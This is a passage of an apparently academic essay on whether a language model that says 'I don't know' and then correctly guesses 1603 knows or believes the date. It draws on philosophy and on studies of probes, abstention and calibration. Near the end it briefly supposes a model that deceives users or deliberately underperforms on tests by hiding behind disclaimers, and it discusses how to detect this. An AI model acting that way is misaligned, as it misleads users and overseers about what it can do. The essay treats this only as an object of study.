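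Ling and colleagues suggest how training could make a model say too often that it does not know. After the first stage of training, developers usually train a model on many examples of good responses to users, a stage called *instruction tuning*. In some examples, the right response is to abstain because the question has no answer, and in others because the question is too hard for the model. The response is the same in both cases, so the model may learn simply that abstaining is acceptable when a question looks difficult.

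To test this, Ling and colleagues compared versions of a small model, Olmo-3-7B, as it processed the logic problems in successive stages, or layers. Adding "Unknown" as an option made the model more likely to choose it. This increase came mainly from the last 8 of 33 layers and was much larger in the instruction-tuned version. They infer that the last layers override a correct answer present in earlier ones. However, they did not look for "true" or "false" in the earlier layers, so the evidence for an override is indirect.

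They also compared four sizes of Gemma 4, with and without instruction tuning. Instruction tuning made the two smaller models abstain considerably more often but had little effect on abstention in the two larger ones. Larger models may therefore be less prone to this fault, though four models from one family are limited evidence.

### Answers in a model's internal states

Researchers sometimes find signs of the right answer inside a model that has given the wrong one. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) call this *hidden knowledge* in *Inside-Out*. To measure a model's "knowledge" of a question, they pair each right answer with each plausible wrong one, score the answers by some method, and calculate the share of pairs in which the right answer scores higher. The model has perfect knowledge, in their sense, if the right answer scores higher in every pair.

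An external method scores answers using only the probabilities that the model assigns to words. It might use the probability that the model would write a given answer, or the probability that it would reply "True" if asked whether that answer was correct. An internal method may use anything that the model computes while producing those probabilities. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal method ranks the answers clearly better than every external method.

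For their internal method, the researchers trained a *probe*, a simple statistical classifier that uses a model's internal state after the model has read a question and an answer to estimate how likely the answer is to be right. They trained it on different questions from those in the test, so that it could not rely on memorised answers. The test had about 1,700 questions, which asked who someone's spouse was, who wrote a book, who manufactured a product or which label released a record. For each question, the model generated 1,000 answers, and the researchers added the right answer if it was missing.

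One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine, and the model, Gemma 2, was far more likely to write "BMW" than anything else. Two answers were acceptable, "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo", and four were wrong, making eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The model was more likely to write the right answer than the wrong one in three of these pairs. Asking it whether each answer was true ranked the right answer higher in five pairs, and the probe did so in all eight.

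The probe did better than the external methods for all three models in the study. The average gap was 40% in relative terms, which could mean a rise from 0.5 to 0.7 in the share of pairs ranked correctly. The gap ranged from 14% for a Llama model to 57% for Gemma 2. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts.

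Hidden knowledge in this sense depends only on which answer scores higher, so knowledge of an answer can be perfect even when the best answer has a low score. In the bus example, the probe gave "Volvo Buses" a probability of only 0.465 of being right. That was well above the other answers, but by the probe's estimate "Volvo Buses" was still slightly more likely to be wrong than right.

The practical benefit was also modest. When the researchers used the probe to choose among the 1,000 answers, average accuracy rose from 21.2% to 23.7%. It would have reached 32.0% if the right answer had always been among them. They studied only small models, because the method requires so much computing, and asked each question in only one way. They did not check whether a model that had one fact, such as that Paris is the capital of France, also had related ones, such as that Paris is in France. They could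 try only a few external methods, and a better one might have reduced the gap.

These models are not much like Jean, because they give wrong answers without saying that they are guessing, and the probe, not the model, picks out the right answer. The result is more like Voss and Paller's scalp recordings, which showed a difference between old and new images that participants could not report. Another of Gekhman and colleagues' results has a better human comparison, the variation in which Kate cannot produce the date but can pick it from a list. For all three models, asking whether each answer was correct gave a more accurate ranking than using how likely the model was to write it.

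### What stated confidence tracks

A model in Jean's position would give a right answer and report that it is probably wrong. To compare such a model with Jean, we need some idea of what its report means. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, asked models to answer questions and then rate their confidence. Later, he showed them their answers and asked them either to stand by each one, so that a user would see it, or to replace it with "I don't know".

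If we compare a random right answer with a random wrong one, the right answer would always have the higher confidence rating if stated confidence were a perfect guide, and half the time if it were useless. When the four models that answered without writing out their reasoning chose ratings from a list of verbal labels, the right answer had the higher rating between 53% and 65% of the time. The probabilities that the models assigned to their answers were a better guide, and were higher for the right answer between 62% and 80% of the time.

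A model's stated confidence predicted whether it would stand by its answer better than it predicted whether the answer was correct. The difference averaged 16 points on the same scale across eight models, some of which wrote out their reasoning.

Some gap of this kind is expected. If a model stands by an answer whenever its confidence is high enough, its confidence will predict whether it stands by the answer better than it predicts whether the answer is right. To test whether this explained the whole gap, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that the answer probabilities could account for. For the models that did not write out their reasoning, the remainder still predicted whether they would stand by their answers, but had essentially no connection with whether those answers were right.

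Jean's hesitation is similar in that it shows Tom that Jean is not prepared to stand by "1603" but gives him little evidence about whether 1603 is correct.

Other research also suggests that a model's stated confidence is a poor guide to its internal probabilities. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in 30 models. Across answers within a task, the average correlation was only 0.135, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no relation. One reason is that many models give nearly every answer a high rating, such as 8 or 10 out of 10, so the ratings do little to distinguish one answer from another. The internal probabilities can also be inaccurate, so when the two disagree, the stated confidence is not necessarily the one that is wrong.

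Words are no easier to interpret than numbers. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares the probabilities that people associate with 115 expressions, such as "toss-up" and "definite", with how models use such expressions. Models often call an answer "possible" when they are much less uncertain about it than a person using that word would be. So a model that calls its answer "possible" may sound more unsure, and therefore more like Jean, than it should.

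Clear cases of low confidence in right answers are also hard to find because overconfidence is more common. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) tested five small models on a difficult set of questions with ten options each. The models got 16% to 29% right, but their average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points higher than their accuracy. Overconfidence was worst on these difficult questions and much less consistent on easier ones.

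Instruction tuning seems to make overconfidence worse, even though it can also make small models abstain too often. Zhang and colleagues found that the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was 0.287 for instruction-tuned models and 0.191 for models without instruction tuning. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, found a similar difference in six pairs of models, whether they measured confidence by probabilities or by asking the models to state it. The same model can have both faults, since it may decline questions whenever the instructions allow it to and still claim to be nearly certain whenever it answers.

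Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also showed each model a question with a possible answer and asked how confident it was that the answer was correct. The conversation presented the answer, in exactly the same words, sometimes as the model's own and sometimes as the user's. The models were more confident when the answer appeared to be their own, by an average of 16 to 27 points depending on how the researchers measured confidence. Jean has the opposite bias, since he doubts "1603" when he says it himself and accepts it as soon as he hears it from Tom.

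## What the rival views imply for such a model and its honesty

Suppose someone asks a language model when Elizabeth I died, and it replies, "I don't know. If I have to guess, 1603." The date is right, and it appeared many times in the model's training text. Each of the main views about Jean and Kate depends on something we can't learn from the reply alone, so even someone with a firm view about either of them can't yet say the same about the model.

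### Four verdicts on one reply

On Radford's view, the model knows the date without believing it. This is right only if the model writes "1603" because of what it learned in training, is fairly reliable about this date, and lacks the tendencies that go with belief. If it used 1603 without hesitation whenever it wrote a timeline of English monarchs, and produced the disclaimer only when someone asked for the date directly, it would have most of those tendencies. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel would then have little reason to treat it as a borderline case rather than a case of belief.

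Lehrer would say that the model has correct information but not knowledge. His verdict best fits a model in which nothing distinguishes a date it learned from one it made up. But the probabilities that models assign to their answers often separate right answers from wrong ones to some extent, so a model may contain evidence about its own reliability that Jean lacks. Lehrer could reply that this evidence helps only if the model can use it to assess the date. If researchers can find the evidence in the model's internal numbers but the model's replies do not depend on it, the researchers may be able to know that 1603 is right even though the model cannot.

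On Rose and Schaffer's account, the model may both know and believe the date while something masks the belief. The date would have to be available for the model to endorse, and something separate, perhaps an instruction such as "Do not state dates unless you are certain", would have to prevent it from doing so. If the developer deletes the instruction and the model then says simply "Elizabeth I died in 1603", we have some reason to think it believed this all along, since the deletion gave it no new information about Elizabeth.

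The view that belief is a best guess sets the lowest standard for belief, since the model only has to favor 1603 over every other year. A single reply of "1603" does not show that the model meets even this standard, because models usually choose their words partly at random, with likelier words chosen more often. If a model gives 1603 a probability of 0.2 and 1605 a probability of 0.3, it will write "1603" about one time in five, although 1605 is its best guess. A best guess of 1603 would not show that the model knows the date either, since a model that had learned only that Elizabeth died early in the seventeenth century might also happen to prefer 1603.

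### What it would take for a model to believe something

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, ask when it would be useful to credit a model with beliefs. We can find out how confident people are by offering them bets, but a model has no use for money. However, researchers can see and change every number inside a model, so they can look there for a *representation of truth*, a way in which the model marks sentences as true or false, or as more or less likely, and uses those marks to work out what to write. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions for such a representation, which it can meet to varying degrees.

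*Accuracy* requires the marks to be right for sentences we would expect the model to get right, such as "Paris is the capital of France". Accuracy alone is not enough. Azaria and Mitchell trained a probe to tell true sentences from false ones, and it was right about common facts over 80% of the time. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences containing "not", its accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. The probe had presumably learned to detect something that correlates with truth only in simple affirmative sentences.

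*Coherence* requires the marks to fit together. A model that marks "Elizabeth I died in 1603" as true should also mark "1603 was the year of Elizabeth I's death" as true and "Elizabeth I did not die in 1603" as false. The marks should also extend to combinations, such as "Elizabeth I died in 1603 and Paris is in France".

*Uniformity* requires that researchers can read the marks in the same way whatever the subject, so that a method tested on cities also works on monarchs. Models may not meet this condition. Marks and Tegmark found signs that a model represents truth differently in affirmative and negative sentences, even when both are about cities. But Herrmann and Levinstein include the condition mainly because it makes a representation useful to researchers, and they accept that a model could track the truth in a more piecemeal way. A lack of uniformity would therefore make a model's beliefs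 harder to find without showing that it had none.

*Use* requires the marks to affect what the model writes roughly as beliefs affect what people do. Researchers can test this by changing a mark. In an imaginary example from Herrmann and Levinstein, a user going out in the rain asks whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple, and the model recommends the umbrella. If researchers push its mark for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, and it then recommends the newspaper, it was probably using that mark. They could do the same with the sentence about Elizabeth and see whether the model still guesses 1603.

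These conditions concern whether a model has beliefs in general, but a representation that met them would also help us judge whether the model believes the date of Elizabeth's death. If the model marked "Elizabeth I died in 1603" as clearly true and still wrote "I don't know", that would support Rose and Schaffer's verdict. If it marked the sentence as probably false, the model would be more like Jean. A mark in between would fit the view that there is no definite answer to whether the model believes the sentence.

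However, a model may not have a single level of confidence. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, treat belief as a degree of confidence and measure it by asking the model how confident it is, by looking at the probabilities it gives its words, and by sampling several answers to the same question. In one experiment, they gave models explanations that reached the right answer through guesswork or vague memories. GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy on science questions rose from 67% to 85%, but its average stated confidence stayed at about 84%. On the other two measures, models' confidence tended to rise slightly. So anyone who says that belief is confidence must also say which measure they mean.

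### Definitions of knowledge for models

In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) adapt five philosophical definitions of knowledge to language models. They count a model as believing a claim if it has high confidence in that claim compared with the alternatives. The table shows what each definition would require of a model that says "1603".

| Definition | What the model needs in order to know the date |
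|---|---|
| True belief | High confidence in 1603 and in everything that follows from it, and no belief that conflicts with it |
| Justified true belief | High confidence in 1603, and a justification that people can at least partly inspect |
| Knowledge as basic | The date in its "knowledge bank", a store of what it knows |
| Intellectual virtue | High confidence in 1603 that results only from aiming at the truth |
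| Predictive accuracy | Probably the same as for true belief, but only for relevant consequences |

Four of these definitions include belief, so a model with low confidence in 1603 would not know the date by any of those four. Radford would object that they assume knowledge requires belief, which he denies. The answer also depends on what "high compared with the alternatives" means. If the model gives 1603 a probability of 0.2 and no other year more than 0.02, then 1603 is at least ten times as likely as any other year but still probably wrong. If this counts as high confidence, the model can believe the date in something like Holguín's sense, and may know it.

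Fierro and colleagues take the definition of knowledge as basic from Williamson. It has no belief condition, which might seem to help Radford, but Williamson himself accepts the entailment thesis. Under this definition, a model knows whatever is in its knowledge bank, and Fierro and colleagues know of nobody who has found such a bank in a language model. If the bank contains whatever the model writes, the model would know that Elizabeth died in 1605 whenever it wrote that she did, which is absurd. Fierro and colleagues advise against using the definition, and 84% of the philosophers they surveyed disagreed with it.

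The true-belief definition is too strict in another way. When Fierro and colleagues asked Llama 3, a model from Meta, whether platypuses are mammals, it said that they are. It also said that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals do not, which together imply that platypuses are not mammals. By the true-belief definition, Llama 3 doesn't know that platypuses are mammals. But many people who know this would also say that mammals don't lay eggs, meaning that they normally don't. The predictive definition is more sensible here. It counts Llama 3 as knowing that platypuses are mammals, because what the model said about mammals is true in most cases.

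### The sceptic's reply

A sceptic will think none of these definitions should apply to language models. Of the philosophers Fierro and colleagues surveyed, 54% said such models do not know things at present and 11% said they do. Computer scientists were almost evenly divided.

*Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) gives one reason to doubt that such a model knows or believes anything. A bare language model, one not built into a larger system, produces likely continuations of a text. If the text is about a quiz contestant who has just denied knowing any history, "I don't know" and a hesitant guess are both likely continuations. The paper adds that a model cannot fully take part in the human practice of telling the truth, because it does not inhabit the world that people share. For the sceptic, then, the model neither knows nor believes the date, and its disclaimer is not an admission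 of ignorance. Like a history book, it is therefore not a counterexample to the entailment thesis.

Herrmann and Levinstein reply that we cannot infer how a system achieves the goal of its training from the goal alone. Evolution favoured humans who left descendants, but having true beliefs often helped them to do so. Likewise, keeping track of when things happened may make it easier to predict text about English history. This is a good reply to the claim that models *only* predict text, but it does not show that any model has beliefs, which Herrmann and Levinstein leave open. They also set aside the question of how a model's words connect with the world, so they do not answer the sceptic's other point.

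### How the model differs from Jean

Jean's disclaimer is his honest opinion of himself, but a model's may be only a form of words that training has made likely.

Some evidence suggests that "I don't know" can depend on more than that. After Gemma 4, a Google model, had answered a question, Kumaran used its internal state to predict whether it would later stand by the answer or replace it with "I don't know". Kumaran had not yet told the model that it would have this choice. Given one answer that the model kept and one that it withdrew, the prediction ranked them correctly 94% of the time. A similar method for telling right answers from wrong ones succeeded only 66% of the time. So the withdrawals reflected something that varied from answer to answer, but it was more like a readiness to stand by an answer than an opinion about whether the answer was right. Kumaran warns that a model's report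 about itself may track something other than what the report seems to mean.

Like Jean, the model that answers "1603" gives its disclaimer before its guess. When Kumaran made the same prediction from Gemma 4's state before it had answered, the figure fell from 94% to 68%. A disclaimer given before the answer may therefore depend less on the particular answer than one given after it.

Models can also misdescribe themselves when their behaviour is quite regular. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had models choose between two options, such as drugs that differed in safety, efficacy and two other attributes, and say which attribute mattered most. A simple statistical formula fitted to each model's earlier choices predicted its new choices about 80% of the time. But the model named the attribute that best explained its choice, according to the formula, only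 61% of the time. Some of the mismatch may come from errors in the formula. Still, if belief is a matter of stable patterns in behaviour, as Schwitzgebel thinks, a model's choices may show more about what it believes than its self-descriptions do, just as Juliet's behaviour towards her student athletes may show more about her beliefs than what she says about herself.

### Whether a learned habit can mask a belief

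Kate's panic will pass, but a model's learned habit of abstaining may last as long as the model does. If it does, the habit is a lasting part of the model, which makes it harder to say that the habit masks a belief.

Handfield and Bird, in *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*, raise this difficulty in a debate about rule-following. They reject the suggestion that a person who makes mistakes in addition is still disposed to add correctly but has other dispositions that sometimes get in the way. Their reason is that at least some of these other dispositions are relatively permanent and internal to the person. By this standard, panic could still mask Kate's belief, because it is internal but not permanent. A model's permanent habit of abstaining could not be a mask, so we would have to say that the model was not disposed to endorse the date.

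*Superficial dispositionalism* (2010) argues that if we accept masks at all, we should accept internal ones. A person with a weightlifter's muscles might have a permanent tremor that prevents her from ever lifting anything heavy. We are inclined to say that she is strong but cannot show it, since she has the muscles that make other people strong. To say the same about a model, we would want to find whatever inside it leads it to state other dates without hedging, and show that this is also present in the case of 1603.

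Sometimes we can avoid the question of whether a permanent habit can be a mask. In the experiments by Ling and colleagues, an extra "Unknown" option made models abstain. The option was outside the models, like the packing round a glass, though it made them abstain only because of what they had learned. If a disclaimer disappears when a tester removes such an option, we can treat the option as the mask.

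Even if the disclaimer appears however we ask, researchers might be able to switch off whatever inside the model makes it decline. They should do this for many dates at once. If the model then stated the dates it had learned and went on declining the rest, we could reasonably say that the habit had masked what it believed. If it stated invented dates just as readily, the researchers would only have made it less cautious. Something like this happened when Claude 3.5 Haiku said that Michael Batkin, an invented person, played chess.

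### Whether the disclaimer is honest

The model's "I don't know" could be true, but it could also be a sincere mistake, an empty phrase or a deception.

The model's disclaimer is true if the model does not know the date. The clearest evidence that it does not know would be that it gives 1601 or 1605 just as often as 1603 when someone asks again, which would make its right answer a fluke. If it gives 1603 every time, Lehrer and Radford may agree about everything the model does and still disagree about whether its disclaimer is true.

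The disclaimer is a sincere mistake if the model knows the date but underestimates its own knowledge. To show this, researchers would need to find something inside the model that works as an estimate of whether it can answer, and show that the disclaimer depends on it. Raising the estimate should then make disclaimers rarer. Finding that the model marks "Elizabeth I died in 1603" as true would not be enough, because the disclaimer is about the model's own ability, and the relevant sentence is something like "I can say when Elizabeth I died." A model might represent dates well but represent nothing about its own abilities, and then its disclaimer could not express a mistaken opinion of itself.

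The model might produce the disclaimer whatever it had retained. A tester can check this by asking for famous dates that the model states correctly in other settings, and for the death dates of invented monarchs. If the model disclaims knowledge of both equally often, its disclaimers are no evidence of what it has retained.

To deceive the user, a model that contains the right date must also represent itself as having it, and produce the disclaimer in order to make the user think otherwise. In the cases of hidden knowledge that Gekhman and colleagues found, we have no reason to think the model was hiding anything. Evidence of deception might include reasoning in which the model states the date and then decides to withhold it, or disclaimers that become more common when the model would benefit from seeming ignorant. A model that deliberately underperformed on a test could use disclaimers to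 conceal what it can do. But a model that was trying to conceal the date would be unlikely to offer 1603 as its guess.

A disclaimer can mislead users without being deceptive. If a model's guesses after "I don't know" are right nine times out of ten, users who ignore those guesses will miss many correct answers. Its developers would then have a reason to change the wording, even if they couldn't tell whether the disclaimer was sincere.

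### Saying what you believe and saying what you know

If Tom told Jean to say everything he believed about English history, Jean could reasonably say nothing. He would also say nothing if told to say everything he *knew*, but on Radford's view he would then have failed to do what Tom asked. He would not have been dishonest, because he had no idea that he knew any dates.

Telling a model to say what it believes may be a different instruction from telling it to say what it knows. If the model knows the date without believing it, as Radford's view implies, only the instruction to say what it knows calls for the date. If the model prefers 1603 by luck, and a best guess is enough for belief, only the instruction to say what it believes calls for the date. Rose and Schaffer's verdict implies that both instructions call for it. If the model neither knows nor believes the date, as most of Radford's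 early critics thought about Jean, neither instruction calls for it.

Belief is easier to apply than knowledge as a standard for honesty, because we can usually tell what we believe more easily than what we know, but requiring full belief would rule out some honest statements. Juliet, for example, can honestly tell a colleague that student athletes are as capable as anyone else, because this is her considered judgement and the evidence supports it, even if her behaviour means that she does not fully believe it. A model may be in a similar position if its reasoning supports an answer that it does not consistently rely on elsewhere.

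The developer can avoid both words by asking for an answer and a figure for how often such answers are right. "Probably 1603, and I am right about six in ten questions like this" would be useful whether the reader agrees with Lehrer or Radford. The figure has to be accurate, though, so it would be safer to calculate it from tests than to ask the model for it.

### What a tester can conclude

Suppose a tester asks for the year of Elizabeth's death in twenty different ways, each in a new conversation, and the model answers 1603 eighteen times. It has very probably retained the date. Gekhman and colleagues similarly count a model as knowing a fact perfectly only if it ranks the right answers first however the question is worded. But this result fits both Radford's view that such a model can know the date without believing it and Rose and Schaffer's view that it would believe the date too. It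 is also compatible with Lehrer's view, since he grants that Jean has retained something. Answers scattered between 1590 and 1610 would favour Lehrer's view, or at least the view that the model was guessing.

How often the disclaimer appears is more revealing. If it appears in only three of the twenty replies, it probably depends on the wording, and Rose and Schaffer can say that some wordings mask what the model believes. If it appears in all twenty, Radford's defender has more reason to say that the model lacks the belief, unless a lasting habit can also mask a belief.

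Making the model choose from a list can show that it has retained answers it disclaimed, but only if the tester asks many questions. If it has four options each time and gets 90 out of 100 disclaimed dates right, the formula we used for Jean implies that it has retained about 87 of them. If it gets about 25 right, there is no sign that it has retained any, and its disclaimers look justified. A high score would fit Radford's view and the best-guess view equally well. It would not show that the model believes the dates in any demanding sense, because Jean also answers when Tom presses him.

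Asking about a claim's consequences is a better test of belief. The tester might start a new conversation and ask whether Elizabeth could have signed a letter in May 1604, without mentioning 1603. If the model replies without hedging that she was already dead, it seems to be relying on the date, and it would be odd to deny that the model believes it. If it gives 1603 when asked for the year but says she could have signed the letter, it has the date but doesn't use it, as we would expect if Radford is right.

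The tester should choose consequences that the model is unlikely to have read. Otherwise, the model might have learned separately that, for example, Elizabeth died before the Gunpowder Plot, and say so without using the year of her death. A wrong answer can also mislead, because the model may believe the date but reason badly from it. To check this, the tester can ask similar questions about a monarch whose dates the model states with confidence.

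A model's internal states may help researchers decide between views that predict the same replies. Suppose the model always answers 1603 and always adds a disclaimer. Rose and Schaffer have the better explanation if a probe finds that the model marks the date as clearly true, and researchers can remove the disclaimer by switching off a separate habit of abstaining. If 1603 scores low but higher than any other year, the model seems to have only a best guess. If that guess comes from what the model learned in training, Radford can say that it knows the date without believing it.

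The tester must also check what the probe detects. A probe might give "Elizabeth I died in 1603" a high score just because many texts mention 1603 near Elizabeth's name. It would then probably give a high score to "Elizabeth I was born in 1603" too. Measuring how strongly a model leans towards abstaining is not enough either. In the small model that Ling and colleagues examined layer by layer, they found almost no difference between problems on which it abstained and problems that it got wrong even without an "Unknown" option.

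The best case for Radford would be a model that answers 1603 because of its training, however the tester words the question, but does not rely on the date for anything else. It would also have to keep doing this after researchers had removed every separate source of caution they could find. Lehrer would still deny that the model knew the date, and these results would not refute him.
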